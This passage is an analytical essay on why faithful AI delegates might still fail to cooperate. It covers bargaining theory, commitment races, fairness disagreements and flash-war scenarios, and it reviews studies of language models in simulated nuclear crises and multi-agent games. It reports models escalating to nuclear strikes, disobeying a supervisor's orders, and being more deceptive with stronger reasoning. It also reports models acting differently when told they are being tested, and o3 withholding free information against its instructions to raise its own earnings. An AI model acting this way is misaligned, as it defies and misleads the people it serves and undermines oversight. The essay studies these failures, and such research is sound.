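Standard game theory would not predict two demands of 60, because either delegate would gain by dropping to 40, so the demands are not a Nash equilibrium. But to play an equilibrium, each delegate needs roughly correct beliefs about what the other will do. DiGiovanni's main objection is that delegates have a reason not to form such beliefs, because a delegate that learns its rival's demand before committing may end up with a worse deal than one that stays ignorant.

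A defender of equilibrium could reply that capable systems would form accurate beliefs anyway, by studying each other's past behavior. Economists have proved similar results for players who learn over many rounds. DiGiovanni answers that past behavior may be a poor guide to the current bargain. The other system's earlier choices depended on what it then believed about its own opponents, and it has changed those beliefs since. The earlier stakes may also have been much lower. It is unclear how to extrapolate from this record, and reasonable systems could do so differently.

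He also does not accept that rational systems could predict one another simply by asking what they would do themselves. He thinks it more realistic to expect several clusters of rational systems, whose members can predict one another but not outsiders. In response to the claim that real behaviour fits the theory, he points out that people often depart from equilibrium even in much simpler games. He proposes giving up the search for one solution and asking what each system is likely to believe about the other, and why. Economists have begun to raise similar questions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) asks whether AI agents differ from people in ways that call for new equilibrium concepts.

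DiGiovanni's replies show that capable delegates could hold mistaken beliefs, and the clash over computing time depends on such a mistake. Each delegate put the chance that the other would demand 60 at 20%, when the other was certain to do so. The replies don't show how common such mistakes would be. Suppose hundreds of pairs of laboratories faced the same choice every month and published the results. Demanding 40 would yield more on average if over a third of delegates demanded 60, and less if under a third did, so some would switch until about a third demanded 60. Two delegates who met at random would then clash one time in nine. Experience would make clashes less frequent, but eliminating them would take something more, such as a custom or a coin toss. Delegates would have the least experience to draw on in rare bargains with very high stakes, which worry DiGiovanni most.

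He argues only that the usual arguments for expecting agreement are weaker than they look. He rejects the idea that incompatible demands are inevitable or that rationality requires them, and in the 2023 post he expected smart systems to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. Aggressive demands are risky, and more kinds of opponent will accept a fair demand.

Some of the danger he describes comes from systems with unusual goals, and loyalty to an ordinary principal should reduce it. If Lyon's laboratory urgently needs its first 40 hours and the next 20 would add only a tenth to their value, a loyal delegate would demand 60 only if it thought the chance of a clash was below about 9%. But loyalty gives no such protection when a laboratory needs 60 hours to finish an experiment and can do nothing useful with 40, because that laboratory would want its delegate to risk a clash.

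### Fair demands and commitment races

Many people first respond to such examples by suggesting that each delegate should commit to a fair demand and punish unfair ones in proportion. Suppose Turin's delegate regards 50 hours as fair. If Lyon's demands 60, Turin's accepts with a probability just under five sixths and otherwise refuses. Lyon's delegate then averages slightly less than 50 hours, so it would do better to demand 50.

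This policy works well against a rival that chooses its demand in response. But Turin's delegate chose the policy without considering Lyon's actual demand, so that nobody could exploit it. DiGiovanni asks why Lyon's delegate shouldn't do the same and commit to demanding 60, believing that most opponents will give way. If it did, both laboratories would get nothing one time in six.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a gentler version. When offers clash, both sides make further offers, each somewhat worse for the side making it and slightly worse for the other, until the two meet. The final deal wastes some value but is better than a breakdown, and neither side gains by starting with a larger demand. DiGiovanni agrees that both points hold if both sides adopt the procedure. However, a system that is confident its opponent will back down may refuse to take part, fearing that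 the opponent will ask for more once it is safe from a complete breakdown. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the first system had stayed out, which is hard to verify even for a program whose code is open.

Both sides therefore have a reason to commit before learning what the other has done. Researchers call the result a *commitment race*. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver does the same at the same moment. Schelling's bargainers who commit themselves by letter are in the same position. A system that commits early has also had less time to think about what it is committing to.

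Conditional commitments help with some of this. A system can commit to doing what a wiser version of itself would have decided, or allow for facts it has not yet learned. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent commitments that are foolish because the system overlooked something, such as a fair division nobody had thought of. But each system still has an incentive to ignore the other's demands. If both do so, they are again playing Chicken, and nothing prevents them from having different expectations about who will swerve.

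Condition 6 requires someone to ask the delegates to cooperate before anybody takes an irreversible step. Commitment races make this condition harder to meet. They also make it more dangerous for a system's bargaining skill to lag behind its power, because the system may bind itself before it has learned to bargain well.

### Different standards of fairness

Delegates can also clash when neither is trying to gain an advantage. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when both sides want a fair outcome but disagree about what is fair, which it calls *normative disagreement*.

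In their simplest example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Three well-known standards of fairness give three different answers:

| Standard | What it maximises | Bach (4, 1) | Stravinsky (2, 2) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
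| Utilitarian | The total | 5 | 4 | Bach |
| Egalitarian | The lower payoff | 1 | 2 | Stravinsky |
| Nash | The two payoffs multiplied | 4 | 4 | Toss a coin |

The coin toss yields 3 and 1.5 on average, with a product of 4.5. All three standards are impartial, meaning they would give the same answer if the players swapped places. In a symmetrical game, where Bach yields 3 and 2 and Stravinsky yields 2 and 3, every impartial standard would accept a fair coin toss. The standards give different answers when the players' situations differ, as they usually do in real negotiations.

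Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple learning programs in several games, then made programs from separate training runs play each other. This resembles two companies developing negotiating systems independently. They used two training methods that earlier researchers had designed to produce cooperation. In one method, the programmer gives the learner a standard of fairness. The learner follows it as long as the other player does, and punishes departures from it.

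Learners from separate runs usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, which each have only one sensible way to cooperate. In the repeated concert game and a coin game with unequal rewards, learners did slightly worse with partners that had learned the same standard and much worse with partners that had learned a different one.

The unequal coin game shows how the failure happens. Two players move around a grid. They can collect a shared coin by stepping on it together, which brings the highest total reward but benefits one player more than the other. Each can also collect private coins of its own colour. For a learner that maximises only the total reward, both players should always collect shared coins. For a learner that penalises inequality, the less fortunate player should sometimes take a private coin as compensation.

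Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0, for complete failure, to 1, for the best result by at least one of the standards. Pairs that shared the utilitarian standard scored 0.82, and pairs that shared the inequality-averse one scored 0.95. When the standards differed, one pairing scored only 0.12, but the score was 0.92 when the players swapped standards. This is probably because the game favours one player. If that player cares only about the total, it treats the other's compensation as cheating and punishes it. With the standards swapped, the favoured player would tolerate compensation, but the other never claims any, so they get along. Different standards therefore caused serious harm only when one player claimed something that the other thought it had no right to.

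As a remedy, the team built learners that could follow either standard. When such a learner saw its partner following the other one, it chose again between the two at random, and it punished only behaviour that fit neither standard. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the other flexible instead raised it to 0.91. But a flexible learner ends up following an inflexible partner's standard. A principal who expects flexible opponents therefore has a reason to send an inflexible delegate, just as Lyon's delegate had a reason to demand more from a program that backs down.

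These were small learning systems that could not talk to each other, and each knew the other's rewards exactly. Two language models could at least discuss which standard to use, so the scores are weak evidence of how often modern systems would fail. They do show that methods that reliably produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma may not work in bargaining problems, and they strengthen the case for testing delegates with unfamiliar partners.

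### What credible commitments leave unsettled

DiGiovanni's 2023 post distinguishes problems caused by nature from problems caused by other agents. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides can agree on an outcome they prefer to mutual defection, but they lack a means of holding each other to it (condition 4). Matching texts, proofs and simulations all provide such a means in theory, and more capable delegates would probably be better at building one in practice. The optimists in the 2021 thread had a good case on this condition.

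Condition 5, that the parties can settle on one of several good outcomes, is different because the obstacle is the other delegate, which may be growing more capable at the same rate. Better ways of making commitments can even make this condition harder to meet, since a delegate that can bind itself to a fair division can also bind itself to demanding 60 hours. The laboratories in Lyon and Turin could avoid the problem by agreeing, when they bought the computer, to split spare time equally or to toss a coin each month for the larger share. A loyal delegate might well suggest this, but it would have to do so before either side had committed to a demand, and each side has a reason to commit first.

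## A war between systems that each serve their own government

When two laboratories' delegates clash over computing time, the laboratories lose a month of spare hours. In the 2021 thread on Critch's post, one commenter described how similar failures could destroy countries whose AI systems all mean well. The commenter called this scenario a version of the *flash war*, a conflict between automated military systems that moves too fast for people to stop.

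### The flash war

Two governments leave most military decisions to AI systems because they believe the systems are extremely competent. The systems are more or less intent-aligned, but much worse at handling a crisis than their governments think. Each system makes hair-trigger commitments to strike automatically if the other side crosses certain lines. It tells its government about these commitments and sincerely argues that they are the best strategy and will not lead to catastrophe. When something sets the commitments off, the leaders either have no time to intervene or decide that their best chance is to keep relying on the systems. The systems bargain badly and cannot tell how determined the other side is, so they fight on until humanity is extinct or civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery.

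Nobody in this story lies or disobeys an order. Peace would have been better for both governments, and both delegates are faithful, so conditions 1 and 2 of the sufficiency claim hold. Condition 3 fails because the delegates lack the specific skill of cooperating.

Shulman found it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems this incompetent. He thought an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human orders should be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. He accepted that bargaining problems could lead to mutual destruction, but thought this should not surprise the leaders, because their systems would have given them calibrated forecasts, in which events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

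For this reply to hold, the adviser doesn't need to know how to reach a settlement with the rival. It only has to warn its government that automatic retaliation carries, say, a one-in-ten chance of destroying the country. The government can then refuse to automate retaliation. If it goes ahead anyway, it is knowingly taking a gamble, which the sufficiency claim was never meant to cover.

The commenter answered that leaders may misjudge how well their systems handle crises. Having seen the systems outperform people at many other tasks, leaders may assume they will do so in crises too, and competition may push leaders to deploy them before testing them properly. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter added that if leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because researchers on cooperation had already built realistic simulations for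 testing the systems and tools for seeing how they reason about rivals. Shulman considered this work unnecessary, but his optimism would then depend partly on it.

Forecasts may be worse here than elsewhere, because no system has past wars between AI systems to learn from and the outcome depends on commitments that the rival may be hiding. But a well-calibrated forecaster would report its uncertainty, which would be a good argument against hair triggers. The flash war therefore requires advisers that are overconfident as well as bad at forecasting crises, and leaders who fail to notice.

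### Why rational governments fight

War is puzzling even without AI, because it destroys things that both sides could have kept. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders don't agree, before fighting, on the settlement that a war would eventually produce.

Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute something worth 100 to each. If they go to war, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives A more than 40 and less than 60. The countries may still fight, even though two well-informed advisers could work this out in seconds.

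One reason is private information. Suppose A doesn't know whether a war would cost B 10 or 40. If the cost is 10, B expects 40 from war and will accept no less. If the cost is 40, B expects only 10 and will accept 10. A can make one offer. It avoids war and keeps 60 if it offers 40. If it offers 10, it keeps 90 if B accepts and expects 40 from war if B refuses. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 40, the low offer yields 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70 on average, which is more than 60. A faithful and competent adviser would therefore recommend the low offer, despite its 40% risk of war. B could announce that its cost is low, but A would have no reason to believe it, because B would announce this whether or not it was true.

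Countries may also fight because power is shifting between them. Suppose they know each other's costs, which are again 10 each, but by next year B will be strong enough to win four wars out of five. A would then expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from fighting, and B would expect 70, so A could get at most 30 from a settlement next year. If most of the value of the disputed territory lies in later years, A does better by attacking now, when it can expect 40. Both would prefer a lasting agreement that gave A 45 and B 55, but A knows that B will want to renegotiate once it is stronger. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that B could commit itself not to become much more powerful or to compensate A for its weaker position, if it had a credible way of doing so.

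A similar difficulty arises when the countries cannot divide what they are fighting over. The Center gives the example of a holy site. The countries could draw lots, which would be worth 50 to each on average, compared with 40 from fighting. But the loser would get 0 by accepting the result and 40 by fighting, so the draw helps only if something binds the loser to it.

Advanced AI systems might overcome some of these obstacles. If A's strength depends on a secret weapon, A cannot reveal the weapon without giving B a chance to copy it. But A could disclose its strength on condition that B commits not to exploit the secret. The two sides could then settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as the war, and neither would suffer the losses of fighting. If both sides can make such conditional disclosures and commitments, an efficient equilibrium always exists.

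Sometimes being able to prove their strength is enough to get countries to reveal it. The country with the strongest army has a reason to prove it, then so does the next strongest, and eventually everyone treats silence as a sign of weakness. But this fails if the proof would also reveal secrets that the country needs to protect.

The Center gives several reasons why capable systems might still fight. A complex system's willingness to fight may be so hard to summarise that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. Making commitments slightly more credible might also make things worse, because countries that can make more believable threats may make more of them, and then have to carry some out. Even if all commitments were perfectly credible, they could still clash, as with the laboratories in Lyon and Turin.

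### A misreading or a missing skill

An intent-aligned system has an obvious safeguard. Before it does anything irreversible, it can ask its principal. Clifton and colleagues include this safeguard in a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. According to their tree, intent-aligned systems can get into an unendorsed conflict only if

1. at least one of them lacks a cooperative capability, or has misunderstood what its overseer wants in matters of cooperation; *and*
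2. consulting the overseer does not prevent the conflict.

The systems might lack the ability to prove their intentions, make believable promises or avoid clashing commitments. A system might also misjudge what its principal would give up to avoid a fight, or how she would want to think through a difficult bargain. Clifton and colleagues worry in particular about systems that learn from people's behaviour and copy their biases along with their aims. For example, people often assume that whatever one side gains in a negotiation, the other must lose. A system that mistook this assumption for its principal's considered view could reject settlements she would have welcomed.

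Clifton and colleagues judge whether a principal endorses a conflict by her considered view when she deployed the system, so her approval on the day of the war doesn't settle the matter. In the flash war, the systems consult their governments and the governments approve, but the conflict can still count as unendorsed because they approved it because of bad advice.

They describe several ways faithful systems could end up in such a conflict. One is that developers settle early on a design that cannot solve problems of information or commitment. For example, a government might rush an air-defence system into service without giving outsiders any way to inspect it. If the system asked for instructions during a later crisis, the president might tell it to prove to the rival that no attack is coming. The system would understand the order perfectly but be unable to carry it out.

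A system may also change its principal's preferences without intending to. If an adviser presented every concession to a president as a humiliation for months, the president might come to prefer war. Asking the president would then only confirm the preference the adviser had caused. A catastrophe could also leave the overseers unable to stop a system from acting on its misunderstanding. For example, an attack might cut off the capital, and the system might wrongly guess that its dead or unreachable leaders would have wanted massive retaliation.

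In the 2021 thread, the commenter added that leaders may choose not to take back control even if they can. Once the fighting has started, they may believe that their systems fight better than they would, or that pausing to take over would put them at a decisive disadvantage.

### When it is enough to ask first

Asking is a good way to correct misread preferences. If A's adviser isn't sure whether its government would accept 42 rather than fight, it can ask, and a yes settles the matter. This works only if the adviser realises it is unsure, the question reaches someone in time, and that person's judgment doesn't simply repeat the adviser's own opinion.

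Asking the government helps less when the system lacks a skill. The government can stop a bad plan if it sees what is wrong with it, or if it refuses certain kinds of plan whatever the arguments for them. A president who never authorises automatic retaliation is safe from at least that part of the flash war, even if the adviser is persuasive and incompetent. But most leaders rely on an adviser because they cannot judge every plan themselves.

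Consultation between a system and its own government may not help at all when the obstacle lies between the two governments. In the example of private information, A's adviser could explain the low offer and its 40% risk of war, and a government that cared only about its average result would still approve, because the average is 70 with the low offer and 60 without it. Both governments would be better off if A could verify B's costs, but A's government and its adviser cannot do that by talking to each other. Consultation is also risky if each side fears that the other will strike first, because a government that stops to think may lose the chance to act.

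Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already promised a form of consultation. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have each said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise rules out a launch without any human decision, but language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the person deciding. The promise protects against bad advice from a model only if that person has the time and independent information to question it.

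### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study so far of how language models behave in imaginary crises. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, and each model faced a copy of itself in one of them.

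Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. They chose their actions simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40.

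| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| **Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further** | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| **Reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| **Wins over other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins over other models, with deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

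At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The list of actions included eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated in response only about a quarter of the time.

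The models were largely doing what their briefings encouraged, so these figures are weaker evidence than they look that language models cannot keep the peace. In one scenario, Payne told them that failing to strike first meant certain destruction and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, he warned that backing down would cause allies to defect. In a third, the side with more territory at the deadline would win everything. He described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. The scoring also rewarded escalation, and threats to destroy cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon.

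A related criticism is that Payne prompted the models to imitate the Cold War. He responds that they behaved very differently with the same briefings. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, even while it was losing, but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. So the briefings did not determine everything the models did. But they gave all three models a reason to escalate, and GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without a deadline was arguably the clearest departure from its briefing.

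The games are also a poor test of the sufficiency claim. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so the two sides had little to gain from agreeing beyond avoiding destruction. Neither could make a binding promise. Each model also played the head of government and had no principal to consult, so the games didn't test the safeguard in the fault tree.

The games are more informative about private information. Whenever a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had pushed it there. In one case it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as controlled and limited to military targets.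 A model could say publicly that it had not meant to escalate, but it could not prove this. Some models reasoned that they could exploit an accident by letting the other side think they were reckless.

The games also bear on Shulman's claim that capable systems would see disaster coming. The models predicted their opponent's next move every turn, and were fairly accurate in games without a deadline. But deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 behaved, and its opponents were slow to adjust. In one game Gemini considered that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but predicted another threat and lost to an all-out attack that same turn. Models that recognized the danger did not always act cautiously, either. Playing against its own copy, Claude described the situation as "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. A model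 advising a government might have given it a useful warning, but Payne's games did not include anyone for the models to warn.

Models have also escalated when their briefing did not ask for it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier models act for several imaginary nations. All the models they tested escalated at some point, even in a scenario intended to be neutral, with no initial conflict. Violent and nuclear actions occurred, but rarely. This is better evidence of a tendency in the models themselves than Payne's games are, though the models tested are several generations old.

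*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes other simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations and found that stronger reasoning often increased the risk of catastrophic behaviour and deception. A system that ignores a direct order not to strike isn't serving its government, so these are failures of condition 2. They are a good reason to work on alignment, but they aren't evidence of how faithful systems would treat one another.

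Jensen and colleagues studied models as advisers instead of leaders. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about how far to escalate in a crisis, and asked eight models to choose a course of action for various real countries. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of its answers. Almost all of these were threats. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the rates don't show whether the advice was bad or whether a government would have endorsed it.

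The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who plans to consult one. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice. A rival who used a copy of the model to predict that advice could not be sure the copy would give the same answer.

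Testing may also give leaders a false picture of their systems, as the commenter in the 2021 thread feared. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, some newer than those Payne used, to play a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's rating dropped.

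The models' priorities changed too. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and he measured their willingness to fight, not their skill at avoiding a war. But a defence ministry that announced its alignment test this way would learn little about the advice it would get in a real crisis. Even without the sentence, models may recognise a test from subtler clues.

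## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Payne's simulated crises gave the models little reason to agree on anything. Other researchers have given language models games in which players benefit from cooperating. Their results are more relevant to the lag claim, that delegates' skill at cooperating will fall behind what their principals need. But delegates can fail to cooperate for several reasons, most of which do not support the claim.

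Suppose the sale of the printing press goes badly for the buyer. The buyer's assistant may have misread what the firm wanted, for instance by putting a friendly conversation ahead of the price. It may have understood the firm but lacked the skill to find a price that would have suited both sides. Or it may have faithfully pursued the firm's narrow interest by keeping the money in a one-off exchange that no court would enforce, while the seller's assistant kept the press.

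A failure to cooperate directly supports the orthogonality objection only if it comes from a lack of skill. If a delegate misreads its principal, the remedy is alignment research or clearer instructions, since a delegate that understood and cared about what its principal wanted would behave differently. If a delegate faithfully pursues a narrow interest, it is doing its job, and the principals lack a way to make promises binding (condition 4).

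### Withholding help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents that had no reason not to cooperate. Ten copies of one model worked in an imaginary company for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always had two tasks, each task required four pieces, and a public directory showed who held what. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. Sending was free, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

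The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, answer every request truthfully, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A program that did this finished 204 tasks on average. The table gives each model's output as a share of that maximum.

| Model | Agents decide everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
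| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The last two columns come from two versions of the experiment meant to separate withholding from incompetence. In one, the system sent every useful request automatically, so the agents mainly had to answer. In the other, it answered every request automatically, so the agents only had to ask and submit. OpenAI's o3 could ask and submit, since it reached 95% of the maximum when answers were automatic, but it reached only 15% when requests were automatic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, helped when asked but was bad at asking.

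The agents' private notes support this reading of o3. Yadav and colleagues searched them for mentions of withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and found such mentions in 39% of o3's notes but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

The split is less convincing for o3-mini. When it sent its own requests, it answered 95% of the requests it received and reached half the maximum output, and its notes almost never mentioned withholding. Its output fell to 17% only when the system sent requests on its behalf, and it then submitted just 61% of the tasks it could have finished. The large number of messages may have distracted it.

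Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece sent. It nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. The second was to tell the agents the best policy. This doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%, but o3 completed only 63 tasks. The third was to hide from each agent the others' earnings, public messages and its own earlier notes. This helped the weaker models most. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, but its results varied enough between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

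o3 seems to have withheld information because it was pursuing its own earnings in spite of its instructions. Those instructions asked it to raise the group's revenue, and it lost nothing by sending information, so it was not serving a principal's narrow interest. If it had merely misjudged how to raise that revenue, telling it to answer every request should have fixed most of the problem, but the bonus worked better. Its withholding was therefore mainly a case of misreading or disregarding the principal. GPT-4.1-mini did lack skill, but it did badly at nearly everything in the game, whereas the orthogonality objection concerns delegates that are capable in other ways.

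Yadav and colleagues also report that capability did not predict cooperation. The correlation between a model's output and its score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by people's preferences among their answers, was 0.16. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence about the general relationship. o3 cooperated less than the weaker o3-mini, but this one comparison does not show that more capable models typically cooperate less.

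The ranking stayed broadly the same in games of 10 and 30 rounds. Most models finished more tasks in total with 20 agents than with ten, but DeepSeek-R1 did not. All eight models date from 2025. Every group consisted of copies of one model with a common goal, so the experiment did not test whether agents acting for different principals could reach an agreement.

### When users copy the best earners

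In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose members had conflicting interests. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, first in words and then as programs. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game, 9,216 in total across the three models.

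In the public goods game, each player has one unit per round to keep or contribute. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. In a group of four, a contributor gets back half of its own unit, a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03, a net loss of about 0.97. In the second game, a collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, which runs out if too many of them take too much. The players were anonymous and could not talk, and each saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

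Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two kinds of prompt. After every four games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and was more likely to copy that user's choice if that user had earned more. The pressure to copy higher earners was mild, since a user copied someone with equal earnings half the time and copied a higher earner at most 73% of the time, however large the gap. The table shows where the population settled after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

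| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4: welfare** | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| **Groups of 4: users with group-minded prompts** | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| **Groups of 64: welfare** | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| **Groups of 64: users with group-minded prompts** | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In the larger groups, selfish delegates took over and almost everyone ended up poor. The 23% score in the collective-risk game is no better than the 24% that groups would score if nobody ever contributed. Small groups did better, probably because four group-minded users sometimes met by chance. They earned a lot together, and others copied them.

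The collapse in large groups mostly shows delegates faithfully pursuing their principals' narrow interests. Users who chose selfish prompts got selfish strategies, which earned more than the other strategies. Each user's choice was sensible individually, but together the choices left all the users worse off, as with the two owners who each gain by offering their manager a bonus. Better negotiators could not have helped, because the players had no way to negotiate or make promises.

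One result does look like a lack of skill. Groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only half the possible welfare in the shared-resource game, although simple restraint would have preserved the resource. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well there. All three models were small and cheap, and the researchers ran them with little reasoning to save money, so a stronger Gemini model might have avoided the problem. The simulation also leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and any reason other than earnings for choosing a delegate.

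### Paying the same whatever the risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used the same collective-risk game as Fernández Domingos and colleagues. Six players with 40 units each must contribute 120 in total over ten rounds, or risk losing whatever they have left. Huynh and colleagues varied this risk from 0 to 100%, instead of fixing it at 90%.

If every player contributes 20, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 36 when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. Contributing as a group therefore raises players' average earnings only if the risk is above 50%, and with no risk a contribution helps nobody.

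The experiment used five models, each from a different company. In the first set of games, the prompt described the rules but did not state the player's goal. Another prompt used more neutral language and added that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows each player's average contribution, out of 40, in groups of identical models.

| Model | No risk, goal not stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
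|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models contributed when there was nothing to protect. Claude and Gemini did so because they misread what the principal wanted, since they almost stopped contributing once the prompt stated the goal. Neutral language alone made little difference. If a user sent such a model into a negotiation without stating what mattered, it might act as if it had a duty to contribute.

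Stating the goal did not make most models adjust their contributions to the size of the risk. Claude and Gemini contributed as much when the risk was 10% as when it was 90%. A very cautious principal might want this, but few would pay half their money to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing it all. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly contributed more when the risk was higher. Grok contributed nearly everything in every condition, and its groups kept paying long after they had reached the target.

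Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, outside the game, whether contributing an equal share or contributing nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer for each level of risk, but their contributions in the game stayed about the same. This suggests that a model can be better at advising on the game than at playing it. However, the game prompt in this test still did not state the player's goal, so the gap may partly reflect uncertainty about what to aim for.

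Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five programs that followed fixed rules, to see how the models responded to others' conduct. The models adjusted to their partners but seldom found the best reply. They played perfectly in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best play was to contribute an equal share, which they tended to do anyway. When the partners contributed nothing, Qwen and Grok each wasted more than 11 units after the target had become impossible to reach. The other three models stopped contributing almost immediately once the outcome was settled. The waste reflects a lack of skill, though perhaps at arithmetic more than at cooperation, because the prompt did not show the running total.

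Qwen's play in the last round is better evidence of poor cooperative skill. It usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups of Qwen players reached the target in only 2% of games. Withholding the last contribution hurt Qwen's own principal as well as the others. Suppose the risk is 90% and the other five players are about to pay their share. A Qwen player that has paid 18 has 22 left. If it pays the last 2, it keeps 20 for certain. Otherwise it has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 22, which is worth 2.2 on average.

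This habit also hurt better players in the same group. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Claude's groups contributed slightly more than necessary, so they could cover the shortfall. Testing each model only with copies of itself would not have revealed this problem.

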